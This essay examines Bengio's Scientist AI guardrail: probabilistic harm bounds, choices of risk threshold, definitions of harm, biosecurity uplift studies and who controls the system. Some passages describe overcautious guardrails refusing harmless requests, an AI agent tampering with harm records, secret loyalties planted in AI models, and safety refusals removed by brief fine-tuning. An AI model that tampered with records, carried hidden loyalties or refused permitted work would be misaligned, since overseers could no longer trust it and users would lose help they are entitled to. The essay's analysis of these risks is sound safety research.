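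Some theories are more plausible than others, so the method takes each theory's posterior probability into account. The simpler of two main results applies when the observations are independent and all come from the same unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product. Bengio and colleagues proved that after enough observations, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

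The numbers from the mayor's table illustrate this if they instead describe three theories about whether a chemical plant will explode. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its estimated probability of an explosion gives 0.0007, 0.0025 and 0.03, so the guardrail uses the third theory's estimate of 0.6. If further evidence cut the third theory's posterior to 0.001 and moved the lost weight to the first, the third theory's product would fall to 0.0006. The second theory would then have the highest product, and the guardrail would use its estimate of 0.01. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, so an engineer couldn't use it to tell whether she had made enough.

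The other main result allows the observations to depend on one another and the source to change. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it kept. For the chemical plant, the three theories' shares of that combined posterior are 1, about 0.26 and 0.05. With α at 0.05, the guardrail keeps all three theories and uses a harm estimate of 0.6. With α at 0.10, it drops the third theory and uses an estimate of 0.01.

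Bengio and colleagues proved that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's estimate never falls below the true probability of harm. If engineers want 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If they also think that the true theory had a prior probability of at least 0.01, they have to set α below 0.0005.

How small α must be depends heavily on the prior. Under the prior proposed for Scientist AI, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe might start at around 2^−100. Then α would have to be below about 4 × 10^−32, and the guardrail might have to keep an enormous number of very unlikely theories. It would block the action if even one of them predicted disaster. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of excessive caution among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

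Their small experiment shows the trade-off. A program repeatedly chose among ten actions and learned which ones gave the most reward. A reward above a set level counted as an explosion and ended the run, to imitate a situation where reward conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 simulations of up to 25 steps with each guardrail. With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. A guardrail that averaged over theories had no explosions when its limit was strict and many when it was loose. At middling values of α, the cautious guardrail performed much like the averaging one, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

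Both results assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero. They also assume that somebody has already specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, with any ambiguity included among the theories. In the experiment, harm was a number above a set level, so the definition needed no interpretation. The method needs a source of data about what is harmful, although it does not require developers to write a formal safety rule. Bengio and colleagues left building that source to future work.

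### Whether evidence can choose between readings

More observations can help show which theory about the chemical plant is right. They can single out a reading of "harm" only if the readings predict different observations, and the same is true of the two theories of the power grid.

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the data do not identify the correct meaning of H. One theory interprets H as "harm has occurred" and another as "someone has recorded that harm has occurred". As long as the records are correct, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio between their probabilities does not change. Their predictions differ only when the recording fails, for example because an AI agent has tampered with it. The data then favour the wrong theory, because it predicts the false record. A sufficiently cautious guardrail would keep both theories until that point. If the guardrail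 also counted tampering with the records as harm, it could try to block the first attempt.

In that example, the designers at least know which reading they want. With the mayor, they may disagree about whether losing a career should count as harm. More data about her career would not resolve the disagreement, so they might ask other people to label examples as harmful or harmless and let the Predictor learn from the labels.

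Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether a comedian's joke about a religious minority is harmful. Of the 20 who belong to the minority, 18 say yes, as do 8 of the other 80. The joke would be labeled harmless by a majority vote of all 100 people, since only 26% call it harmful, but harmful by a majority vote of the people it is about. Even if the Predictor learned to forecast both results perfectly, the developer would still have to decide whose answers to use.

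She could find out whether she has this problem by measuring how often the labellers agree, provided she looked at the groups separately. Two people picked at random from the same group would agree about 81% of the time, and their disagreements might look like a few careless answers. A member of the minority and a person from outside it would agree only 18% of the time. Better training would make the labellers less careless but would not remove a difference in what they care about.

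She could raise agreement by writing more detailed instructions. If she told the labellers to call a joke harmful only when it urges violence, almost all of them might give the same answer. But she alone would have decided that humiliation does not count as harm, and the high agreement would show only that her instructions were clear. Bengio and colleagues also think it impractical to label enough examples by hand to cover a whole safety rule. They prefer to have the system learn to interpret ordinary language. It would then learn from what people have written about harm, and those people also disagree about what counts.

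### Harms that almost everyone recognizes

People disagree much less about the largest harms. Nearly every country has joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, including many that agree on little else. Their membership is evidence about governments rather than the people they represent, and some governments may have signed because they had no use for such weapons. Still, hardly anyone would object if designers counted an engineered plague that killed a million people as harm.

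Designers who define H as an outcome do not need people to agree about how to avoid it. No country that has nuclear weapons, for example, has joined the treaty that bans them. Some of these governments argue that their weapons prevent wars, while critics think the weapons make a catastrophe more likely. Both sides could still accept "a nuclear explosion kills at least 100,000 people" as a definition of H, since they disagree largely about what would prevent that event. The Predictor could then estimate how a given answer would affect the probability of such an explosion.

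Many of the difficult choices also matter less at this scale. Raising the cut-off from 10 poisonings to 20 could easily change whether the cooperative gets its answer, but raising it from 100,000 deaths to 200,000 would make little difference to a question about how to spread a plague. The exact default matters less because few of the victims would have died soon anyway. A plague counts on all three readings of "seriously harms", so averaging and the worst-reading rule would usually lead to the same decision. If causing a plague through a guarded system would take many coordinated errors, a plague is also closer than an offensive joke to the kind of harm the 2026 theorem covers.

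People agree less about some of the other large harms that designers might want to include. A government that monitors all its citizens may say it is protecting them from terrorism, and the citizens may disagree about whether it is right. People also have to agree on how many resources are too many for one actor to gather.

Designers could avoid most of these disputes by limiting H to mass deaths. A guardrail with that definition would allow both the forecast about the mayor's health and the advice that the cooperative spray its rice. But a hospital or newspaper using the system would have to write its own rules for the harms it is most likely to cause.

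## How much added risk is too much

After defining the harmful event, H, designers still have to decide how much an answer may raise its probability. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a guardrail should allow or block an action "based on our risk tolerances". In their 2026 design, that tolerance consists of a limit for each answer and a limit for the whole deployment.

### The rule for a single answer

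The guardrail for the insecticide had a limit of 5 percentage points. The rule in the 2026 paper instead uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The guardrail converts the Predictor's two estimates of the probability of H, with the answer and with silence, to log-odds and subtracts:

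added risk = log-odds of H with the answer − log-odds of H with silence

The guardrail withholds an answer when the added risk is at least α, a number the designers choose. If α is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), it withholds any answer that at least doubles the odds of H. If α is 0.10, it withholds any answer that raises the odds by about 10.5% or more. Because the guardrail counts negative added risk as zero, an α of zero would block every answer, even those that make people safer.

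At a probability of zero, the log-odds are infinitely low, so any increase looks infinitely large. Bengio and colleagues therefore round very small probabilities up to a fixed floor, which the designers also have to choose. If the floor is one in a million, a rise from one in a billion to one in a million counts as no increase.

### Deriving a limit from costs

Economists would usually derive such a limit from costs and benefits. If an answer is worth B and the harm would cost L, releasing the answer gains B but adds an expected loss of L times the added probability of harm. The scaffold should release it only if

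added probability of H < B / L

For example, a vaccine laboratory asks how to grow a virus faster. The answer would save a week's work, worth $5,000, but the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a deadly outbreak by 1 in 10 million. The laboratory's director and a health official accept both figures and agree that an outbreak would kill 10,000 people. The director values preventing a death at $1 million, which makes L $10 billion and her limit 1 in 2 million, so she would release the answer. The official values it at $10 million, which lowers his limit to 1 in 20 million, so he would withhold the answer.

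They could also disagree because they have different stakes in the outcome. If the director counted only the $100 million an outbreak would cost her own laboratory, her limit would rise to 1 in 20,000. As Rudner argued, how sure people need to be depends on how bad they think a mistake would be.

B also varies from answer to answer. An answer that rescues a vaccine programme is worth more than one that settles a bet, so it justifies more risk, but the 2026 rule applies the same α to both.

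### The choice of scale

The cost rule uses the added probability, while the 2026 rule uses the change in log-odds, and they can lead to opposite decisions. Doubling the odds raises a risk of one in a million to two in a million, and a risk of 20% to 33%. Both changes add 0.69 to the log-odds, so the 2026 rule treats them alike, although the second adds about 130,000 times as much probability.

| Risk with silence | Risk after the odds double | Added probability | Rise in log-odds that would add 1 percentage point |
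|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.0001 points | 9.2 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 points | 0.70 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 points | 0.06 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | 0.04 |

The last column shows that no single α can enforce a limit of 1 percentage point. A designer would need an α of 9.2 for the rarest harm and 0.04 for one with a 50% chance of happening.

Measuring added risk in log-odds has an advantage for rare disasters. A guardrail with a limit of 1 percentage point would release an answer that raised the chance of an engineered plague from one in a million to one in a thousand. The log-odds would rise by 6.9, so a guardrail that limits the rise to α = 0.7 would withhold the answer. The cost rule would usually withhold it too, but someone would first have to assign a number to the harm a plague would do.

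A limit on the increase in log-odds is much more permissive about harms that are already likely. If H is "a pandemic begins within 20 years" and its probability is 20%, a guardrail with α at 0.7 would release an answer that raised it to 33%. Designers could make the same α far stricter by defining H as a pandemic that somebody causes with the system's help, because the risk if the system stayed silent would then be close to zero.

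Bengio and colleagues note that their measure needs no assumption about the background probability of harm, since it counts only what an answer adds. But for a given α, the amount an answer is allowed to add still depends on that background. If the yearly risk of a pandemic rose from 1% to 10% for unrelated reasons, the same guardrail would start to release answers that added several percentage points to that risk.

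### Many small increases

Because α applies to one answer at a time, the 2026 paper also limits how far all the answers released during a deployment may together raise the log-odds of H, compared with a system that never answers. Bengio and colleagues call this limit a normative threshold, which the designer sets.

The total can exceed the deployment limit even if every answer stays below α. With α at 0.01, the guardrail would release 1,000 answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.009. If these increases added up, the total would be 9, which would multiply the odds by about 8,100 and raise a risk of one in a million to 0.8%. Another 1,000 such answers would raise the risk above 98%.

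Increases in risk can add up like this when each answer makes the next one more useful, such as when someone asks for a dangerous procedure one step at a time. The scaffold can include the earlier questions in the guardrail's input, but the person could spread those questions over several accounts. Answers to unconnected people are less dangerous together. If 1,000 strangers each get an answer that adds a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the total added chance is about 0.1%.

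Perfect estimates would not solve this problem. In their 2024 simulation, Bengio and colleagues included a "cheating" guardrail that knew the true probability of harm for every action. With a limit of 0.1 per action, explosions were still frequent. A 10% risk at each step of a full 25-step run gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

According to the 2026 paper, designers have to check or assume that the total stays within the deployment limit. If they know the maximum number of answers, they could divide the limit equally among them. But dividing a limit of 0.69 among a million answers leaves about 0.0000007 for each, far less than the likely error in the Predictor's estimates. Designers could instead keep a running budget, which would leave room for a few riskier answers. Someone would then have to decide whether a cancer researcher may use up risk that a vaccine laboratory will need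 later. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of such budgets to future work.

A stricter deployment limit also weakens the safety theorem's guarantee, because more networks then count as dangerous. Suppose one random network in a billion would exceed a limit of 0.69, but one in 100,000 would exceed a limit of 0.07. If training can multiply these shares by at most 10, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most 1 in 100 million under the looser limit and 1 in 10,000 under the stricter one. The designers have to choose between a lower limit on added risk and greater confidence that the Predictor stays within the limit. Bengio and colleagues say their framework describes this trade-off but doesn't resolve it.

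### When silence costs lives

Both limits use silence as the baseline for judging an answer, and the 2026 paper assumes that silence is the cautious option. That assumption fails when an emergency doctor whose patient has swallowed poison asks for the dose of an antidote that is deadly in excess. The answer would cut the patient's risk of dying from the poison from 30% to 5%, but it would raise the risk of a fatal overdose from 0.1% to 2% because the doctor might misread it.

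If H is "the patient dies of an overdose", answering raises the log-odds of H by 3.0, and the guardrail withholds the dose unless α is above 3.0. Withholding it would lead to about 23 more deaths for every 100 such patients. If the hospital raised α above 3.0 to allow this answer, it would also allow every other answer that multiplied the odds of a fatal overdose by up to 20.

The designers could redefine H as the patient's death from any cause. Answering would then lower the risk from about 30% to 7%, and the guardrail would release the dose. But when the risk without an answer is 30%, an α of 0.7 would also allow a confusing answer that raised it to 46%.

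The cost rule gives a clearer answer here. The dose prevents 25 deaths from poison per 100 patients and causes about 2 from overdoses, so silence is better only if a death from the hospital's advice is more than 13 times as bad as one from the poison. Some hospitals might give extra weight to deaths they cause, but few would weight them that heavily.

In the 2026 design, "noprediction" can trigger a fallback, such as passing the question to a human poison specialist. The patient then only has to wait for the specialist to reply, though in the middle of the night that wait may be too long.

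Silence can also become more dangerous as people come to rely on the system. Suppose an old dam above a town has a 10% chance of failing this winter. The town used to employ an engineer who would have spotted four in five failures early enough to evacuate everyone, so the risk of a mass drowning was 2%. The council then bought a forecasting system and dismissed her. If the system stays silent, the risk is 10%. If it issues poor warnings that catch only half of failures, the risk is 5%. The guardrail would allow these warnings because they halve the risk compared with silence, even though the town was safer with the engineer.

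### Wrong refusals and wrong answers

Lowering α makes a guardrail answer fewer dangerous requests but refuse more harmless ones. For example, a service might receive a million biology questions a month, 100 of them from people who plan to hurt someone. Tightening the limit might cut the number of dangerous questions it answers from 20 to 5 but raise the share of harmless questions it refuses from 1% to 10%. The service would then refuse about 90,000 more harmless questions a month, or 6,000 for each additional dangerous one it blocks.

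This is worthwhile only if answering a dangerous request does more than 6,000 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. Counting refusals cannot show whether it does, because the harm also depends on how much the answers help an attacker. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, points to experiments that measure whether AI assistance changes what people can do.

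### How much a chatbot helps a novice

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use leading chatbots as well, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the chatbot users (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

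So few people finished that the true success rate with chatbots could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times as high. A guardrail based on this result alone could therefore wrongly treat the chatbots as adding no risk. The chatbot group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

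After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They calculated that chatbots multiplied the success rate by about 1.4 on a typical task of this kind and by 1.32 on the core sequence, where the plausible range was 0.69 to 2.35. The table shows the internet group's 6.6% multiplied by three of these figures.

| Estimate | Success rate with chatbots | Rise in log-odds |
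|---|---|---|
| Raw result | 5.2% | 0 |
| Pooled estimate | 8.7% | 0.30 |
| Upper end of the pooled range | 15.5% | 0.95 |

A limit of 0.7 on the total rise would permit this help under the first two estimates and forbid it under the last. These figures cover eight weeks of use rather than one answer. The chatbot users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the 39 sessions. If every prompt contributed equally, even a total rise of 0.95 would be about 0.001 per prompt, so a limit of 0.01 per answer would have allowed every answer.

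The log-odds scale makes such results easier to use. If ten times as many people tried to build a weapon, the risks with and without chatbots would both rise roughly tenfold, so the difference in log-odds would stay about the same. A designer using the cost rule, however, would need to know how many people are likely to try, which a laboratory trial cannot show.

The effect may also be larger with newer models. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) presented a new analysis of the trial by the nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND. It examined one task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 chatbot users who requested materials as choosing correctly. But laboratory notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their final attempt, and another 4 used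 the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did.

Their success rate of 41% suggests that bad advice, as well as poor manual skill, held the novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind that advice, and therefore think a repeat of the trial could show a larger effect.

Other evidence is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, without doing any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that its model gave novices no material help but cautioned that the sample was small and included a significant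 outlier.

Reflection compared its model with a rival, Kimi K3, rather than with no AI. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much danger one more model adds. But if every company used the best existing model as its baseline, ten models in a row could each add a little risk and all pass.

Companies have had to set limits before this evidence was complete. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. This standard is much stricter than waiting until such help is likely.

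The 2026 guardrail uses a single probability for each option, so it would treat a well-measured rise of 0.30 the same as a guess that averages 0.30. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued for applying the precautionary principle to catastrophic risks of unknown likelihood. Designers could follow this advice by lowering α where evidence is limited, but two people who agreed on the evidence could still disagree about how much to lower it.

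### A number that people can dispute

A supporter of Scientist AI could reply that writing the limit down is an improvement. An auditor can read α in the scaffold's code, a regulator can demand a lower value, and programmers can change it without retraining the Predictor. By contrast, a human expert who refuses a request on instinct may not know how much risk she would accept.

People can debate the value of α usefully only if they know its effects. Most patients couldn't say whether their hospital should set α at 0.1 or 0.7, but they could more easily judge a report estimating that setting it at 0.1 would have blocked 4,000 questions last year and prevented two overdoses, while 0.7 would have blocked 300 and prevented one.

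Designers also have to notice that the number is wrong before they can revise it. Users complain about needless refusals within minutes, but a limit that is too loose for rare disasters may go unnoticed for years. If designers think the yearly risk of an engineered plague is one in a million when it is really one in a thousand, they still have a 99% chance of seeing ten years without one. Meanwhile, users would be pressing them to loosen the limit further. The hospital could count its overdoses and correct α within a year, but the designers of a guardrail against plagues would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the results of repeating the novice trial with each new generation of models.

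## Whom the operators serve

A guardrail against plagues works only while the operators, the people who run the system, leave it on. They can edit the scaffold and decide whose questions it accepts. Because the Predictor has no aims of its own, its answers would be equally accurate for a swindler and a hospital.

### What the designers concede

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio warned that advanced AI could harm people either on its own or because of human instructions. The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues covers only harm that comes from the AI itself, and excludes cases where people deliberately use an honest Predictor to cause harm. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that his mathematics does not guarantee that bad people won't use the AI for something bad.

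The argument also does not cover agents that someone builds around the Predictor, like the one Tallinn described in 2011. Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero plans to build such agents itself, but would have them use the Predictor to check each action against a safety goal as well as the user's goal.

Someone else could leave out the question about safety. Suppose a landlord wants a tenant to leave. His software drafts 1,000 letters and queries the Predictor for the probability that each one would make her move out within a month. The Predictor returns 4% for a polite request and 35% for a letter that hints at violence, so the software sends the threat. Both predictions are accurate, and the preference for an empty flat comes from the landlord's few lines of code rather than from the Predictor.

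A guardrail could block the letter if H covered intimidation, but a landlord who ran his own copy could delete the guardrail. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues accepted that hostile actors might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, and that regulations and treaties can only reduce this risk. They suggested that people might therefore need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them, and that Scientist AI could help researchers find out whether building one is possible. Such an agent would bring back the problem of specifying values.

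In 2023, Bengio sketched an early version of the idea, in which AI would do the science and people would do the ethics. Critics replied with the broader objection that some people have very bad ethics, so a tool that made them more powerful could do great harm without having a goal. An AI that understood ethics better than people do might even be safer if it could act for itself. But whoever trained that AI would have to decide what counts as good ethics, so much the same people would still be in charge.

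Preventing accidents is also worthwhile even if it does not prevent crimes. Carmakers are right to install reliable brakes even though they help bank robbers get away.

### How a few people could take power

The comparison with brakes is less reassuring if someone misusing AI might take control of the police. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that obedient AI could help a small group seize power. In the past, this required help from many people, including soldiers who could refuse orders and civil servants who could leak the plan. A leader whose AI systems did this work would need far fewer people. Davidson and his co-authors also worried that developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, and that a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

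A plot that needs fewer human helpers is less likely to be exposed. As a rough illustration, suppose a plot needs 200 officials, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them exposes it is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If AI agents replaced all but 10 of them, that chance would rise to about 90%.

A Predictor that only answered questions could help the leader choose the officials, though it could not replace them. If he asked it how likely each of several thousand officials was to talk, and picked 200 who each had a 0.1% chance of talking, the plot would have about an 82% chance of staying secret.

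Bengio, too, worries about a worldwide dictatorship built on AI. He told Wiblin that this is probably more likely than losing control of AI, because he now sees a way to avoid losing control. He wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate each other. Some countries could start before the rest joined. They would have to decide what counts as domination, because he includes economic domination, and a country that uses AI to run its factories more cheaply might unintentionally put its neighbour's factories out of business.

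Davidson and his co-authors proposed that developers forbid their systems to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. If a court and an opposition party had the same Predictor as the president, they could ask it whether he was planning a coup. Sharing access among many groups makes a coup harder, but each additional group raises the risk of a plague, which takes only one malicious user.

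Designers could also count a coup as a harmful event. Bengio and colleagues already give the concentration of resources in a single actor as an example of H. Including coups in H would stop a user from plotting one with the system's help, but it would not stop an operator who can rewrite H.

### Setting the rules, asking and overruling

Different people could set a system's rules, decide who may use it and overrule those decisions. In a national poison-information service built on a Predictor, for example, the health ministry might choose the prior, H and α. The service's managers might decide who gets an account, and a court might have the power to overrule both the ministry and the managers.

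Suppose the ministry chooses sensible rules and gives every citizen an account, but no court can overrule it. After a scandal over contaminated water, the minister adds "the government loses public trust" to H. The guardrail then withholds accurate answers about the water because they would make a loss of trust more likely. The Predictor is working correctly, and the better it forecasts public opinion, the more effective the censorship becomes.

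Good rules also do little for people who can't ask the AI questions. If only large companies could afford accounts, a manufacturer could use the AI to learn that its solvent was likely to poison its workers, but the workers couldn't use it to find out.

Deciding who may ask is harder when the answer could help a poisoner. The scaffold can pass a question's context to the guardrail, and that context might include the user's nationality. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 chemists from one country who ask about a certain compound intend to hurt someone, compared with 1 in 1,000 from another. If the guardrail's limit works out to 1 in 2,000, it answers the chemists from the first country and refuses those from the second, even though 999 in 1,000 of them are harmless.

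The refusal may be unfair even if the estimates are perfectly accurate. The operators could leave nationality out, which would make the guardrail less accurate, or ask everyone for an employer's reference, which would exclude chemists who work alone. A right of appeal would help harmless people who are refused, provided someone outside the service heard the appeals.

### Restricted access in September 2026

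AI companies already give different customers different versions of the same model. In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for classifying dangerous capabilities. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In the same month, Anthropic released one model under two names with different safeguards.

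Both companies made these decisions themselves. OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical", judged that Astra met it and chose the testers. Restricting access is reasonable, because defenders can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get it. But a small hospital checking its own network may need the same help as a bank, and it depends on OpenAI to recognize it as a defender. OpenAI has said it plans to widen access.

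A Scientist AI could work the same way, with one Predictor behind several scaffolds. A vaccine laboratory might get a high α and the public a low one. Which scaffold a person could use would matter more as the Predictor improved.

Some companies have a body that can overrule their managers. Anthropic's founders made it a benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a commercial one. They gave control to a charitable trust whose independent trustees have experience in fields such as AI safety and national security (Hwang and Lund, 2025). The trustees can restrain the managers, which the hospital can't do. But the public does not elect the trustees, and Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of its shareholders can change the trust's powers.

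### What binds LawZero

LawZero is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who would gain if it sold Scientist AI to a dangerous customer. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero chose this structure to insulate itself from "market and government pressures".

In January 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a board of six. Its chair is Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, and its members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a former justice of California's supreme court. Bengio, LawZero's co-president and scientific director, also sits on the board. So does the chief executive of Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded and where LawZero began.

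LawZero also has a Global Advisory Council, whose first member was Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. In March, LawZero announced the second, Jacinda Ardern (*Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*, 2026). Council members are unpaid.

The board and council share the job of overseeing strategy and keeping LawZero to its mission of developing AI "as a global public good". Their priorities for the first year were raising money, securing computing power and expanding abroad. Neither announcement gives the council power to block a release or sets out how LawZero would decide who may use Scientist AI. A nonprofit's board can normally replace its managers, so LawZero's could probably overrule them. Someone outside who objected to the board's choice of H would have to rely on persuasion, which might work because the six people involved have reputations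 to protect.

Funders can apply pressure too. LawZero began with about $30 million in donations, and its early backers included Tallinn, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The total was about $35 million by the time of Bengio's interview with Wiblin. In September 2026, the Canadian and German governments committed several times as much. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany's at 100 million euros. LawZero also has support from Nvidia, which sells chips to companies whose agents the guardrail is supposed to check.

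The Canadian minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said in LawZero's funding announcement that the country needs AI systems that "reflect our values and protect our interests". Protecting Canada's interests may conflict with serving everyone. For example, an accurate forecast could help another country win a trade dispute with Canada. This doesn't show that either government will interfere, and having two makes it harder for one to dictate terms. But if most of LawZero's money comes from governments, its nonprofit status protects it less from pressure by ministers than from pressure by customers.

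LawZero might not operate a full-scale Scientist AI. Bengio told Wiblin that training one at the scale of the leading models would cost billions. TRT World reports that he hopes to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund the training. If a company trained its own version, LawZero's board could not choose H unless the company had agreed to that in exchange for LawZero's help. Bengio and his colleagues have published their theory, so a company could also try to build one without asking LawZero.

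An outside authority could constrain whoever ran the system. TVN24 reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called in September 2026 for a world body, independent of the companies, to oversee the AI industry. Governments would have to create that body and then agree on who could overrule it.

### Asking the public

AI companies have experimented with letting the public write some of their chatbots' rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. The sample roughly matched the adult population in age, sex, income and region. In this exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote.

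The organizers did not simply pick the most popular statements. They used a score that, apart from a small correction for groups with few votes, multiplies together the share of each group that agrees:

score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

Suppose one group has 80 members and the other has 20. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one accept a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.18. A statement that 60% of each group accepts has 60% support overall but scores 0.36, so it ranks higher.

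This rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also tends to remove whatever the groups disagree about. For example, the participants were divided about whether a chatbot should put the common good before individual liberty. The scoring would probably remove every statement that would settle how designers should handle the comedian's joke. An ordinary vote count would decide that question in favour of the majority.

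Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The two sets overlapped by about half, and the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The public's model was an experiment, but Anthropic later used this work to add a principle about respecting disability rights to the rules for its commercial models.

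In 2025, OpenAI published a similar exercise called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people in several countries ranked possible answers to difficult requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and drafted changes where the two differed. It adopted some changes and put off or rejected others. For instance, it declined to allow political messages tailored to individual readers because of the danger of persuasion on a huge scale.

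OpenAI may well have been right about that danger. But its decision shows that the participants were advisers, since the company chose which requests they saw and which of their views to adopt. Anthropic was in the same position. Both exercises covered how a model should behave, not who may use it or who can overrule the company.

The method would suit some parts of a Scientist AI better than others. People could usefully vote on whether H should include the loss of a career. Most couldn't say how many bits a theory about electrical substations should take, but they could still choose who appoints the engineers.

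A ministry might be tempted to save money by using the Predictor to forecast how people would vote instead of holding a vote. Even if the forecast were right, the people would have lost the power to surprise the ministry or vote it out.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel gave a reason for taking such procedures seriously. He argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people can accept despite their deep moral disagreements, rather than to discover the true moral theory and put it into a machine. A group that imposed its own theory on everyone else would be dominating them, even if the theory were true.

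Gabriel considered several ways to look for them. One starts from ideas that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights. Another combines people's views by voting. He also discussed John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society.

The veil can change the answer about the insecticide. Suppose a district has 950 people who would each save $100 a year from cheaper rice, and 50 farm workers who would each lose $1,500 through illness. If everyone votes for their own interests, releasing the advice wins by 950 to 50. Behind the veil, each voter has a 5% chance of being a farm worker. A voter who cares only about her average result would still release the advice, because she expects to gain $20, but one who wants to protect herself against the worst position would withhold it.

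The veil stops people from favouring themselves, but they can still disagree about how much a loss to the worst-off should count. In experiments published by Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues in 2023, people played a tree-cutting game with an AI assistant. Those who didn't yet know their own position more often chose to have the assistant help the worst-off player. This is useful evidence about what people consider fair, although a bad position in a game does much less harm than pesticide poisoning.

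Gabriel's argument applies to goal-free AI even though he was writing about aligning AI with human values. The Predictor could calculate the farm workers' losses and estimate how many people would accept each rule. If a company then set H and α on its own, those who disagreed could complain that it had imposed its values on them, however accurate the calculations were. The complaint would be weaker if they had helped to choose the rules and could vote to change them.

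### Compared with an obedient agent

An obedient agent would be more convenient for a malicious operator than a Predictor, because the agent also carries out the plan. With only a Predictor, the landlord has to write his own software or send the letters himself. This slows down an incompetent landlord, but it would hardly slow down a government with its own programmers.

Goal-free AI has a clearer advantage against secret loyalties. A company could train an agent to favour its founder, and perhaps nobody would find that loyalty among billions of parameters. If the operators of a Scientist AI followed the design, they would have to put the loyalty in the prior, the records or the scaffold. An auditor could read the scaffold and notice that H included "the founder loses control of the company". She would find it harder to spot a loyalty in the records. Bengio and colleagues leave deliberately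 engineered priors and data out of their analysis. The auditor would also need to know that the company was running the system it had shown her.

Removing the safeguards might be easier with a goal-free system, because an operator can delete the guardrail from the scaffold but has to retrain an agent that has learned to refuse. However, retraining may take little effort. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on ten examples could remove most of the refusals from one of OpenAI's chatbots.

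An agent with good values of its own might protect people better than either system. It could refuse to help with a coup even if its operators ordered it to, as some soldiers have refused to fire on crowds, whereas a Predictor would keep returning accurate probabilities. But such an agent could also defy a good government, and nobody can yet reliably check which governments it would defy.

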